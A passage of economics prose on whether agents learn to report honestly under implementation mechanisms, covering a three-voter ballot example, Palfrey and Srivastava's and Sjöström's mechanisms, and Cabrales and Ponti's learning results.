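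In the three-voter ballot with private values, by contrast, everyone eventually votes honestly if each voter comes from a large population that starts with some honest and some dishonest voters of both types. A voter who prefers a does better by voting for a whenever the other two votes split. Splits keep happening because some voters of each type vote honestly, and both of these groups grow, so the incentive to vote honestly persists. But this may take a long time. Suppose that, as before, each voter prefers a with probability 0.2. If everyone who prefers b votes honestly but only 1 per cent of those who prefer a do, each vote goes to a with probability 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, so the other two votes split about once in 250 elections.

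The mechanisms that rely most heavily on weak dominance are less likely to have this advantage. In Palfrey and Srivastava's four-part mechanism, a consistent lie does worse only when the other agents make the liar a target, and nothing rewards them for continuing to do so. Antonio Cabrales and Giovanni Ponti found a similar difficulty in 2000 with a simpler mechanism by Sjöström, which needs only one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, after which all further deletions are of strictly dominated ones. When agents gradually shifted towards more successful messages, they could end up in many of the unwanted equilibria, even if every message was in use at the start.

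The result changed when Cabrales and Ponti assumed that agents always choose a best response to what they have seen so far, starting from beliefs that rule nothing out. These agents become more certain about what others will do but never completely certain, so they still expect a dominated message to do slightly worse than the one that dominates it, and play converges to the outcome the principal wants. They always act on very small gains, whereas agents in the earlier model barely respond to them. The bidders in Kagel and Levin's auctions, who kept overbidding at a cost of a few cents, look more like the agents in the earlier model.
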